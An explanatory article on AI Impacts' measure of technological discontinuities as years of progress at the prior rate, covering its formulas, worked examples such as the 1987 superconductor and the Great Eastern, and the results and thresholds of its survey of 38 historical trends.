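# Measuring technological jumps as years of progress at the prior rate

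## What the measure is and why it was devised

One way to measure a technological jump is to count the years the technology would have needed to advance as far at its previous rate of progress. A jump can equal 15 years of progress, or 400, or several thousand. The method comes from the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence (AI). The group searched the history of ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies for sudden advances.

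Superconductors are a simple example. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance when it is cold enough. A Dutch physicist discovered the first one in 1911. It worked only below about 4 kelvin, or 4 degrees above absolute zero, and researchers have looked for ones that work at higher temperatures ever since. By 1986 the record was 35 K, and in 1987 a ceramic of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen raised it to 93 K.

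A gain of 58 K in the record superconducting temperature in one year means little to anyone outside the field. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* compares it with earlier progress. Until then the record had risen by about 0.41 K a year, and at that rate a gain of 58 K would take about 141 years. Since it took only one, the new material arrived about 140 years earlier than it would have at the prior rate.

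### The terms

A progress metric is a quantity that tracks how good a technology is, such as the temperature at which the best superconductor works, the length of the longest bridge span in feet, or the power of an explosive per unit of weight. Most technologies have several. For cotton gins, the machines that strip seeds from cotton, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists the cotton that one worker can gin in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the number of injuries to workers. An invention can be a large jump on one metric and make little difference on another. Nuclear weapons enormously increased explosive power per unit of weight, but they may have made no progress on cost. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an early atomic bomb cost roughly $16,800 for the equivalent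 of a ton of TNT, excluding development costs, compared with about $10,400 for a ton of TNT itself (both in 2014 dollars).

A record series is a dated list of the values on a metric that beat every earlier value. The series for superconductors includes 16 K in 1941, 35 K in 1986, and both 93 K and 105 K in 1987.

The prior trend is the line or curve that describes progress before the jump, and the prior rate is the yearly progress along it. To extrapolate is to continue that line past the last known point, which gives either the value to expect at some later date or the date at which to expect some higher value. The answer depends on the shape of the line, and three shapes matter here:

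- Linear growth adds a constant amount each year: 100, 110, 120, 130.
- Exponential growth adds a constant percentage each year, here 10 per cent: 100, 110, 121, 133.
- Hyperbolic growth adds a rising percentage and heads for infinity at a finite date: a value of 100 doubles in six years, doubles again in three, again in one and a half, and would pass every limit in year 12.

AI Impacts assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly follow something else. Some data do follow a hyperbola. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* fits one to the cargo capacity of the Royal Navy's largest warships, and the curve reaches infinity in about 1869. World economic output over the past 10,000 years also follows a roughly hyperbolic path, according to the essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*. Such growth has to leave its curve before the curve reaches infinity, but until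 then it can look like a series of surprises to anyone who expects an exponential trend.

AI Impacts uses "discontinuity" to mean a new record far above what extrapolating the prior trend would predict. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years by which the new value came early. This equals the number of years the jump would have taken at the prior rate, minus the years that passed since the last record. In the mathematical sense, every new record could be called a discontinuity, because a record series moves in steps, but AI Impacts reports only those that came more than ten years early.

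The definition presupposes that some progress has already happened. The first scooter of a new brand raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, which on this measure is infinitely many years of progress in one go. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) sets such beginnings aside as a separate matter, since every metric that starts at zero has one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a human's.)

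A jump also differs from a growth-rate change, which is a lasting change in the slope of a trend. After a pure jump, the metric keeps rising at its old rate from a higher level. Suppose instead that a metric has been rising by 10 units a year and begins to rise by 50. Each year's result is then only four years ahead of what the old rate would predict from the previous year's result, but after five years the metric is 20 years ahead of the old trend.

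Land speed records behaved rather like this. Soon after the first jet-propelled car, they went from gaining 1.8 miles per hour a year to gaining 164, yet AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years against a linear trend through all the records. More often, a jump and a change of pace come together. The superconductor of 1987 was a jump of 140 years and also the start of a new pace, 5.7 K a year instead of 0.41. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of AI Impacts found 15 trends whose pace had changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. This was a quick count that she thought somebody should check. If it holds up, a jump is a sign of more fast progress to come. Writers on AI do not always distinguish jumps from changes of pace. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* counts both a sudden step in an AI's ability and a sudden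 step in the pace of improvement as discontinuous, though the figure in years captures only the first.

### Why years

One reason for counting in years is that the jumps are measured in different units. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, measured 22,990 tons by an old formula for cargo capacity, when the largest ship in the Royal Navy measured 3,759 tons. The atomic bomb "Fat Man" of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, while the best earlier explosives were about twice as powerful. Neither jump can be compared directly with a temperature difference of 58 K.

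Expressing jumps as multiples removes the units but ignores how fast each metric normally moves. The Great Eastern was about six times as large as the warship, and the new superconductor worked at 2.7 times the old temperature. But a doubling is routine for a metric that doubles every two years and astonishing for one whose last doubling took five centuries. Dividing the size of the jump by the prior rate accounts for this difference. The superconductor then represents 140 years of progress, the Great Eastern around 400 if ship size was growing exponentially, and the bomb around 7,000.

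The other reason for the measure is to show how much warning people had of a jump. Someone planning in 1986 from the trend in record temperatures would have expected a 93 K superconductor in the late 2120s. People plan in years, so measuring the jump in years shows how far off that plan was in a way that measuring it in kelvins or tons does not.

How much warning people had depended on what else they knew. For superconductors, the accepted theory gave no warning, because it seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K. In 1957, the first intercontinental ballistic missile raised the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic by about 500 years' worth of progress, but Grace points out that an observer who followed rockets as well as planes could plausibly have predicted the jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and an unpowered missile has to travel very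 fast to cross an ocean at all, so the first rocket with enough range was bound to be much faster than the planes. The number of years is therefore a fair gauge of surprise for someone who watched only that metric.

### The question about AI

AI Impacts studied historical ships and explosives because it wanted to know whether AI would improve steadily until it reached human-level ability or jump there. *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) explains why this matters. Forecasters could try to predict when human-level AI will arrive from the speed of progress and the distance left to go, or from how quickly automation replaces workers. These indicators are valuable if existing processes continue until AI reaches that level, but much less informative if progress is abrupt, so it helps to know early which kind of progress to expect.

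AI Impacts was also concerned with consequences. It thought that advanced AI arriving with a large discontinuity would arguably be more likely to come sooner than predicted, to shift power and to be dangerous. In its 2018 analysis, it added that a single party could more easily gain a decisive advantage. Others wrote mainly about time to prepare. The journalist Jeremy Hsu observed in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (2015) that a steady rise would let societies adapt. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that before a sudden rise, researchers would need to have the theory of how to keep AI in line with human intentions ready, without any trial and error.

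Some observers thought a leap likely, and Grace listed their reasons. Software seems open to sudden insights, a new algorithm needs no factory, the principles behind intelligence may be simple, and AI might speed up its own development. The historical work was meant to provide a starting point for weighing these arguments. AI Impacts asked how often technologies in general make large jumps, and then whether there is good reason to think AI is different. If large jumps are rare, the arguments that AI is different need to be stronger. In 2018 the group judged the rate to be very low and the arguments about AI unconvincing, but noted that many thinkers on the topic disagreed.

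### How the project developed

The measure began as a rough calculation about bombs. AI Impacts published its study of explosives on December 31, 2014, and nine days later Grace illustrated the result with tree stumps. A weight of explosive that could blow up one stump in the year 800 could blow up just over three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later. Explosive power per unit of weight had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then more than eleven times in a single step. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 550 years or more, that step equaled about 6,000 years of progress.

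The main page of the investigation followed in February 2015. AI Impacts, founded by researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, soon received funding for the work. According to Hsu, the money came from Elon Musk through the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation that chose the projects. The grant summary in the institute's *2015 grant program* (2015) describes much the same plan, which was to search the history of other technologies for jumps in order to judge how probable one was in AI.

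At that stage the group knew of two good examples, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and one moderate one. To find more, in August 2015 it offered a bounty of $50 to $500 for each good example, and asked for jumps measured in the "number of years worth of progress at past rates" (AI Impacts, 2015). The ideal example was a change of more than 20 times normal annual progress, in under a year, on a metric that covered a broad category of things. Another example as good as nuclear weapons would probably earn the full $500. The offer closed in November 2016.

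The group also put the search on its list of promising projects for other researchers. Nuño Sempere took it up in *Discontinuous Progress*, which quotes the brief. The task was to find technologies that may have caused a jump, collect the data, and measure the jump in years of progress at the usual rate. The brief describes programs that play the board game Go as a particularly important case to check.

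Around ninety suggestions came from the bounty, questions on Facebook and Quora, and Google image searches for graphs with abrupt rises. Several people worked on them over the years, using somewhat different methods. In 2019 AI Impacts tried to make the methods more consistent across the collection and wrote them down. The early figures changed a little during the project. Grace's figure for nuclear weapons went from 6,000 years to about 7,000. She first put the jump in superconductors at about 150 years and dated it to 1986; the later figure was 140 years, dated to 1987.

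The main results appeared in April 2020. Among 38 trends, Grace reported ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once on at least one metric. AI Impacts had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it offered the resulting frequencies only as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Grace had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, but the results led her to think large jumps were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common".

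## How the number is calculated

The calculation uses only three points from a record series: the start of the prior trend, the last record before the jump, and the new record. Most of the judgement comes earlier, in choosing a metric, finding the records and deciding which belong to the trend.

### Metrics and records

AI Impacts chose metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which it could find data. It avoided metrics that were almost certain to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. It also avoided near copies of metrics it had already studied. For example, if explosive power per gram makes a large jump, then explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb probably does too, so there is little to learn from checking the second metric.

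For each date, AI Impacts entered the best value it was confident somebody had reached. If a source put a record between 10 and 12, it entered 10. If it knew only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, it entered 2015. Entering 10 when the true value was 12 makes that jump look smaller and the next one look bigger, because the next jump starts from a lower base and the earlier progress seems slower. AI Impacts sometimes noted the higher value when it was likely and would have affected the next result.

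The group searched most thoroughly for records around apparent jumps, because a missing record just before a jump could make two ordinary steps look like one extraordinary one. Missing records matter little in periods when the metric barely moved.

A researcher can test a record only if the series has at least two earlier ones, because calculating a rate takes two points. AI Impacts also left a record untested if earlier ones were probably missing or if the record's value was too uncertain. Such records could still help establish the trend for later ones.

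A related series can sometimes stand in for a missing one. AI Impacts had no long series for the world's largest ships, only for the Royal Navy's largest warships. The world record can never be lower than the Navy's, and AI Impacts estimates that in 1855, three years before the Great Eastern, the world's largest ship was only about 4 per cent heavier than the largest warship. The world record therefore started at least as high as the Navy's and ended at nearly the same level, so it cannot have risen much faster. This means that the Great Eastern's jump of some 400 years, measured against warships, must be at least roughly that large when measured against ships in general.

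### The two formulas

AI Impacts illustrates the method with a metric that has been rising by 2 units a year. The last record was 600 units, and five years later a new development raises the record to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the prior rate. Since five years passed between the records, the discontinuity is 95 years.

In the formula, t is a year and m is a value of the metric. The subscript 0 marks the start of the prior trend, l marks the last record before the jump, and 1 marks the new record.

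| Symbols | Meaning | Superconductors | Great Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0, m0 | Start of the prior trend | 1911, 4.15 K | 1637, 2,500 tons |
| tl, ml | Last record before the jump | 1986, 35 K | 1855, 6,065 tons |
| t1, m1 | New record | 1987, 93 K | 1858, 32,160 tons |

If the prior trend is linear, then:

Linear size = (m1 − ml) × (tl − t0) / (ml − m0) − (t1 − tl)

The prior rate is (ml − m0) / (tl − t0), so the first part of the formula divides the jump by that rate. The last part, t1 − tl, is the time that actually passed.

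For an exponential trend, logarithms replace the values:

Exponential size = (ln m1 − ln ml) × (tl − t0) / (ln ml − ln m0) − (t1 − tl)

Logarithms turn growth by a constant percentage into a straight line. A metric that grows by 10 per cent a year adds about 0.095 to its natural logarithm every year, whether it stands at 100 or at 10,000. Any base gives the same number of years, because changing the base multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number.

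The Great Eastern, for example, was 5.3 times as heavy as the Royal Navy's heaviest warship in 1855. The weight of the navy's heaviest warship, measured by the water it displaces, had grown by a factor of 2.43 over the previous 218 years, or about 0.4 per cent a year. At that rate, growth by a factor of 5.3 would take 410 years. The Great Eastern came three years after 1855, so it was 407 years early.

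### Superconductors in 1987

For superconducting temperatures, AI Impacts drew a linear trend from mercury in 1911 to a ceramic of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen in 1986, a rise of 30.85 K in 75 years. With the 58 K that the new material, YBa2Cu3O7, added a year later, the formula gives the figure of 140 years:

58 × 75 / 30.85 − 1 = 141 − 1 = 140 years

The calculation uses the last record before the jump twice, as the start of the jump and as the end of the prior trend, so an error in that record has a large effect on the result. Grace puts the 1986 material at around 30 K, not 35 K. Using 30 K increases the jump to 63 K, lowers the prior rate from 0.41 to 0.34 K a year, and raises the result to 182 years.

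The new record was also uncertain, but the result is less sensitive to it. The first samples of the new material became superconducting gradually as they cooled from 93 K to 80 K. Using 80 K gives 108 years. The jump exceeds a century under each of these choices, but the figure of 140 is approximate.

### Drawing the prior trend

Each record has its own prior trend, based on earlier records. AI Impacts generally reconsidered the trend at every record, since new data can change its apparent shape, slope or relevant period. Suppose a metric hardly moved from 1900 to 1967 and then began to climb steeply. To test a record from 1992, the group might use a linear trend that starts in 1967 instead of an exponential one that starts in 1900. A researcher made these choices by judging how well a line or curve fitted the points.

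It is not obvious whether researchers should judge the prior trend by what people could have known at the time or with hindsight. The AI Impacts post *Description vs simulated prediction* separates the question of how progress happened from the question of how well a forecaster would have done at the time, which the group had sometimes confused. The two questions usually lead to the same calculation, but the first nonstop aeroplane flight across the Atlantic is an exception. At the time, the data on steamships fit either linear or exponential progress. Later voyages showed that progress was linear, which makes the flight a bigger jump than it would have seemed to a forecaster who expected exponential progress.

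For now, the post favours describing what happened, because this does not require a model of what an imaginary forecaster knew and makes technologies easier to compare. Description can also mislead. The second transatlantic telegraph cable was nearly as large an advance on the first as the first was on sending letters by ship. But the first cable had worked extremely badly, and the second was about as good as a typical high-performance cable of the time. Anyone forecasting its speed would have asked when somebody would lay a normal cable, rather than extrapolating from past records.

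**The rate between two endpoints.** AI Impacts calculated the prior rate by dividing the progress between the first and last points by the years between them, rather than by fitting a line to all the points, as statisticians often do. The records in the middle therefore don't affect the rate. Superconductors reached 16 K in 1941, but if they had reached 10 K or 20 K instead, the 1987 jump would still equal 140 years of progress. The middle records matter only when a researcher decides what shape the trend has and where it begins. AI Impacts considered the average a reasonable guide to yearly progress because the researcher had already made that decision.

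Research on forecasting costs gives this choice some support. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used data up to various past dates to forecast the later costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. Their method starts from the last known cost and extends it at the average rate of the preceding years. This average depends only on the first and last values, as in AI Impacts' calculation, because the values in between cancel out when the yearly changes are added up. Farmer and Lafond report that this method gave more accurate forecasts on average than fitting a line to the logarithm of cost, especially over short periods.

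Starting from the most recent value works well if surprises last. When a cost falls further than expected and later changes build on the new level, that value is a better starting point than the old fitted line, because using the line assumes the surprise is temporary.

The support is partial because Farmer and Lafond forecast yearly costs at most 20 years ahead, while AI Impacts extends trends in occasional records over centuries. Over that long a period, a small error in the rate produces a large error in the extended trend. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the part of the squared error from misjudging the rate grows with the square of the number of years. The rate is also hard to estimate. According to *Simple forecasting models*, a set of statistics notes from Duke University, the average step in a limited sample is generally a poor guide to the current rate for this kind of series.

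AI Impacts extended the trend from the last record, even if that record was itself ahead of expectations. Suppose a trend of 2 units a year leads people to expect 600 units this year, and somebody reaches 650. That record is 25 years early. If somebody reaches 800 five years later, the gain of 150 units equals 75 years of progress at the prior rate. Only five years have passed, so the new record is 70 years early. Measuring from the original trend line would give 95 years, but that would count the first 25 years again.

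The example also shows that the size of a discontinuity depends on how many steps an advance takes. A single record of 800 units would have been a discontinuity of 95 years, but two records split the same advance into discontinuities of 25 and 70 years. In practice the second is usually smaller than this, because the first jump raises the prior rate. This is why land speed records show no large jump against one long linear trend. Grace explains that the fast advances came so close together that none was very far from the average progress up to that point.

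The formula subtracts the years since the last record, so if a hundred years pass without progress and then a hundred years' worth arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero. The record temperature for superconductivity rose from 23.2 K in 1973 to 35 K in 1986, a gain worth about 39 years of progress at the earlier rate. Since 13 years had passed, AI Impacts counted a discontinuity of 26 years.

The subtraction can also produce a negative number. *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record* (James, 2026) reports that the record for superconductors at ordinary pressure, a narrower metric than the one AI Impacts used, had stood at 133 K since 1993. In 2026 a team at the University of Houston reached 151 K by releasing a compressed sample from high pressure very quickly. *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* (Dumé, 2026) reports that the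 material stays in this state for at least three days at 77 K. The average gain from 1911 to 1993 was 1.6 K a year, so another 18 K is worth about 11 years. It took 33 years, so the record came more than 20 years late. It would count as early, by about 11 years, only against the slow progress before 1986.

One big jump could be an isolated event or the start of faster progress. AI Impacts generally kept the old trend after one jump and switched to a faster one after two in a row, so the new trend began at the third point. This keeps one extreme record from creating absurd expectations for the next. It also means that the second record in a period of faster progress can look like another large jump, even if the faster pace has only continued.

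Egypt's Pyramid of Djoser was 62.5 metres tall, while the previous record was 13 metres. About 40 years later, the Meidum Pyramid was taller still. Measured against the trend before Djoser, the Meidum Pyramid also came more than 1,000 years early, but Grace did not count it as a robust discontinuity because it was unclear how the trend should continue after Djoser.

The choice of prior rate matters for superconductors too. Another ceramic reached 105 K in 1987, soon after the 93 K record. AI Impacts still measured the prior rate from 1911, which gave an average of 1.2 K a year, and so counted the extra 12 K as a discontinuity of 10 years. At the previous year's pace of 58 K a year, the same gain would have taken less than three months. The rule arguably called for a switch to a more recent rate by then, since the 1986 record had also been a discontinuity, but AI Impacts applied the rule as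 a general practice, with room for judgement.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more history, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they tested in detail. This favors switching slowly, but it is weak evidence about what to do after a leap like the one from 35 K to 93 K, because their cost data included nothing comparable.

### Units, logarithms and slow trends

Changing units does not affect the result. Converting bridge spans from feet to metres multiplies both the jump and the prior rate by 0.3048, so the factor cancels when one is divided by the other. In the exponential formula, the conversion adds the same constant to every logarithm, and subtracting one logarithm from another removes it.

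Changing the scale's zero point does not affect the result for a linear trend. A gain of 58 K is also a gain of 58 °C, because the Kelvin and Celsius scales differ only by a constant. The change does affect the result for an exponential trend, because a percentage increase makes sense only on a scale that starts from a true zero. Temperatures below 0 °C do not even have a real logarithm when expressed in Celsius.

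Raising the metric to a power changes the result with a linear trend but not with an exponential one. Suppose a cube's edge grows from 10 to 20 metres in ten years and then jumps to 30. With a linear trend, the jump is worth 10 years measured by edge length but about 27 measured by volume. With an exponential trend, it is worth 5.8 years by either measure, because cubing the edge length triples both the jump and the prior rate on a logarithmic scale. A reciprocal is also a power, so dollars per watt and watts per dollar give the same result with an exponential trend but different results with a linear one.

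Using logarithms can therefore change the result a good deal. In the example that gave 95 years, suppose the metric took 100 years to rise from 400 to 600 before it jumped to 800. The linear size is still 95 years, but the exponential size is 66. When a metric rises, the exponential formula always gives the smaller figure for the same three points, because a given gain adds less to the logarithm when the starting value is higher, and the jump starts where the earlier progress ended.

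AI Impacts treated a curve as linear if it did not bend upward, and leaned toward exponential if the shape was ambiguous. For rising metrics, the second rule is cautious because it makes jumps smaller. For metrics that fall as technology improves, such as prices or error rates, it makes them larger. If a price takes 100 years to fall from $400 to $300 and then drops at once to $200, the drop counts as 100 years of progress on a linear trend and 141 on an exponential one.

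The prior rate can have an even larger effect. Halving it doubles the number of years that a jump is worth, so the figure grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. In the example of 600 and 800 units, the same 200-unit jump gives 95 years at a prior rate of 2 units a year, 995 at 0.2, and 9,995 at 0.02. A record series only rises, so its rate cannot be exactly zero, but it can come very close.

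In the records AI Impacts used for the tallest structures ever built, the maximum height rose from 5 metres around 10,000 BC to 169 metres with the Washington Monument in 1884. The average increase was only 1.4 centimetres a year, because nobody surpassed the tallest pyramid for nearly four thousand years of that time. In 1889 the Eiffel Tower added 131 metres, a discontinuity of about 9,450 years. Most of that figure comes from the slowness of the earlier trend, and Grace did not include the tower among the clear jumps of more than a century.

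## What the historical record series show, and where the thresholds fall

AI Impacts counted 63 events, including the building of the Eiffel Tower, as discontinuities of at least ten years. It classed ten of these as clear jumps of more than a century. That number depends partly on history and partly on which technologies the researchers examined and the criteria they set for a jump.

### The sample

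Some of the roughly ninety suggestions that AI Impacts collected named a single development, such as the Burj Khalifa, and others named a trend, such as building heights. When AI Impacts wrote up its methods, it had not examined, or had only partly examined, around fifty of them. It dropped many because it found no relevant data.

The finished study covers 38 trends in 21 areas. Structure height, for example, is one area with four trends: the tallest structure ever built, the tallest freestanding structure ever built, the tallest freestanding structure still standing at each date, and the tallest building.

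AI Impacts had no formal procedure for choosing cases. It wanted to learn roughly how easy large jumps are to find and in what situations they arise. To measure how often they happen, it would have needed a well-defined class of metrics with good data for all of them, and such data rarely exist.

### The totals

| Size | All discontinuities | Robust discontinuities |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate (10 to 100 years) | 49 | 6 |
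| Large (at least 100 years) | 39 | 14 |
| Total | 88 | 20 |

A discontinuity is robust if a researcher judged it to be a clear departure from a well-established trend. Most of the 88 discontinuities did not meet this standard, but about a third of the large ones and about an eighth of the moderate ones did.

One event can break several records, so discontinuities outnumber events. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, counts as three discontinuities of 1,465 years each, because the same ships set records for carrying passengers, weapons and messages across the Atlantic. Grace considers the number of events more interesting than the number of discontinuities, because anyone can define as many similar trends as they like. The 14 large robust discontinuities came from ten events.

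Half of the 88 discontinuities come from six of the 38 trends: the four in structure height and two in the size of the Royal Navy's warships. AI Impacts classes these six as product features, meaning characteristics that are good to have in a product but are not close to its whole purpose. The 16 product-feature trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Grace asked whether jumps come more easily in trends that few people are trying to improve, but she had not tested this.

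Eighteen trends had no discontinuity of ten years or more. They included particle accelerator energy, transatlantic cable capacity, chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018, and syphilis deaths in the United States. An invention can be famous and useful without producing a jump in the obvious statistic. AI Impacts looked at syphilis because of penicillin, but the steepest fall in deaths came slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use.

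Of the trends, 53 per cent had at least one discontinuity, and 32 per cent had a large, robust one. In an average trend, large robust discontinuities made up 1.4 per cent of new records but 14 per cent of total progress. They occurred about once every thousand years per trend. But rates per year are unreliable because some series start with very long periods of poor data. The altitude series, for example, begins around 350,000 BC.

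AI Impacts sought out likely jumps, so these counts give at most an upper bound on how common jumps are. Even that bound is rough, because the group studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

### The ten events

These are the ten events that produced a discontinuity both large and robust:

| Event | Record | New record as a multiple of the old | Discontinuity size in years |
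|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 4.8 | 8,510 |
| Steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Largest ship | 5.3 | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 32 | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Same | 78 | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 2.5 | 227 |
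| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic | 4.1 | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 1.9 | 132 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | 2,400 | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | 35 | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 2.7 | 140 |

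The sizes depend on the shape AI Impacts chose for each prior trend, and a larger multiple does not always mean a larger size.

Four of the ten events involve speed across the Atlantic. Grace explains the jump made by the 1919 flight by the range of planes, whose speed could not count towards this record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, and even this overstates its lead, because it compares the plane's top speed with a liner's average. Planes then got faster for 16 years without affecting the record. When one had the range, all that progress entered the record at once, so the explanation does not require any sudden improvement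 in planes.

The Paris Gun may owe its place in the record series to demand more than to technology. The German army built it to frighten Parisians by shelling the city from 75 miles away, and its shells reached an altitude of about 42 kilometres. It was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, its payload was small, and its barrel needed frequent replacement. Grace suggests that a gun like this may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

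Most of the discontinuities in the study happened after 1800, perhaps because the data for that period are better or because progress sped up. They do not seem to have become steadily more frequent since. Nine events since 1900 produced moderate or large robust discontinuities, and seven of those events had happened by 1960.

### What "robust" adds

The calculation in years treats the prior trend as known. If the earlier records are few or scattered, many lines could fit them, and a new record a century off the best guess may not be surprising. For book production, for example, AI Impacts had one figure every fifty or a hundred years, so a new figure could easily be a hundred years ahead of the curve. The printing press produced a discontinuity of about 180 years, but others in nearby centuries were almost as large, and Grace judged none of them robust.

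She made these judgements without a numerical test. She reasoned that the more ambiguous a trend was, the larger a jump had to be to fall clearly outside it. The first intercontinental missile passed, even though the trend before it was short and unclear, because it was far faster than any plausible continuation of that trend. The record of earlier lights was too sparse for the argon flash, an extremely bright light source of 1943, to pass, even though it represented about 1,000 years of progress at the prior rate.

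The Eiffel Tower's discontinuity of 9,450 years, the largest in the study, also didn't count as robust, because there had been little ongoing progress to depart from. Compared only with freestanding structures that were still standing, the tower was 54 years early, and Grace did count this smaller discontinuity as robust. The project's spreadsheet describes that judgement as a bit questionable, since the recent trend had only four points.

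The spreadsheet has two columns for judgements of this kind. One marks whether the new record clearly diverged from the trend, and it determines which discontinuities count as robust. The other marks whether the record intuitively looks like an impressive jump in a trend that was still progressing. The columns almost always agree. Five entries, including Concorde's for passenger speed, are marked "sort of" in the intuitive column, and Grace counted none of them as robust.

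The Pyramid of Djoser is the only event on which the columns clearly disagree. It counts as a clear divergence, but the intuitive column has a "no" because the data are old and sparse. The previous record was about 1,350 years older, and fewer than five records came before the pyramid. Based on the intuitive column alone, the list would have nine events instead of ten.

One reason to keep the pyramid is that its jump remains large even with a large error in the data. The previous record holder, the Anu Ziggurat in Mesopotamia, is listed at 13 metres, but Grace notes that this may leave out a temple on top that looks about equally tall. Doubling the old record to 26 metres reduces the discontinuity from 8,510 years to about 1,800, still far above a century. The argument against keeping it is that nobody knows what else people built in those 1,350 years, and a single missing structure of 50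 metres would remove most of the jump.

### How the count grew

AI Impacts reported more discontinuities as its work progressed. It knew of three in 2015. By 2018, it had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases. An earlier version of the study's summary then reported 68 discontinuities, 37 of which represented more than 100 years of progress at the prior rate. By April 2020, those totals were 88 and 39.

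Grace attributes the increase to the better suggestions the group received and to its more systematic methods, which picked up many cases that do not look remarkable on a graph. Those cases are mostly the discontinuities she did not judge robust, and she was unsure how much they matter.

Between the last two summaries, the number of large discontinuities rose by two, while the number of moderate ones rose from 31 to 49. Adding or dropping a single area can change the moderate count by that much, since the Royal Navy's warships alone contribute 19. The counts also depend on the rules about what to include. For bridges, AI Impacts measured eight discontinuities, of which five remained when it slightly changed how it extended the trend. The overall total includes five for bridges, and only the George Washington Bridge counts as robust.

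The list of ten events is more stable than the totals. Grace had corrected enough errors to expect that more remained. She thought one or two events on the list might change, but would have been surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

### The thresholds of 10 and 100 years

AI Impacts does not give a reason for choosing thresholds of 10 and 100 years. Hsu reported both in 2015, before the group had collected most of its data, so it cannot have picked them to produce a particular result. The AI Impacts bounty of the same year used a different standard, 20 times normal annual progress, which is closer to a threshold of 20 years.

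Raising the lower threshold from 10 years to 20 reduces the total from 88 to 64. Some entries are very close to the 10-year threshold. For example, the Empire State Building was 9.6 years early as a record for buildings, and it counts as a moderate discontinuity only because that figure rounds to 10.

Raising the upper threshold from 100 to 200 years reduces the number of large discontinuities from 39 to 29. The list of ten events changes less, shrinking to eight as the George Washington Bridge and the superconductor drop out. No robust discontinuity falls between the Burj Khalifa, at 90 years, and the bridge, at 132, so any threshold in between gives the same ten.

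### What a fixed threshold demands

The faster a technology has been improving, the larger the jump needed to pass a threshold measured in years, so a tiny improvement can be enough in a slow technology. In 1569, a new spire made Beauvais Cathedral in France 2 metres taller than any other structure then standing. The height of the tallest standing structure had grown by an average of 1.3 centimetres a year since 10,000 BC, so 2 metres equalled about 158 years of progress. Subtracting the 20 years since the previous record leaves a large discontinuity of 138 years from a height increase of just over 1 per cent, though Grace did not judge it robust.

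When a trend is exponential, a threshold in years corresponds to a growth factor. If a metric grows at a yearly rate g, ten years of progress multiplies it by (1 + g)^10, and a hundred years by (1 + g)^100.

| Yearly growth | Factor for 10 years | Factor for 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (weight of the Royal Navy's largest warships) | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 130 |
| 20% | 6.2 | 83 million |
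| 40% | 29 | 410 trillion |

These factors apply to a record that comes immediately after the previous one. If n years have passed, the exponent for a moderate discontinuity is 10 + n. At 20 per cent growth a year, a record that comes five years after the last must be 15 times as high to count, rather than 6.2 times.

The same improvement can therefore be a large discontinuity at one time and unremarkable at another. The argon flash was about 45 times as intense as the best earlier artificial light. Light intensity had been growing by around half a per cent a year, so the flash represented about 1,000 years of progress at the prior rate. Grace reports that intensity grew by an average of 90 per cent a year over the next 65 years, mainly because of lasers. At that pace, a 45-fold improvement would take about six years, too few to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

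The yearly improvement rates in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) can help show which rows of the table are typical of modern technology. The paper covers 1,757 fields. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, these make up 97 per cent of the US patent system, but researchers had measured performance over time in only 30 of them. The team predicted the rates for the rest from how central each field's patents are in the network of citations between patents.

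Singh and colleagues found that the technological fields they studied improve by an average of 19 per cent a year. More than 60 per cent of the fields improve by less than 12.5 per cent a year, and 83 per cent by less than 25 per cent. In 134 fields the rate is below 5 per cent, and in 201 it is above 36.5 per cent, the rate the team predicted for computer chips. The lowest rate MIT News reports is 2 per cent, for mechanical treatments that remove hair and wrinkles, and the highest is 216 per cent, for a class of systems that exchange information over several channels.

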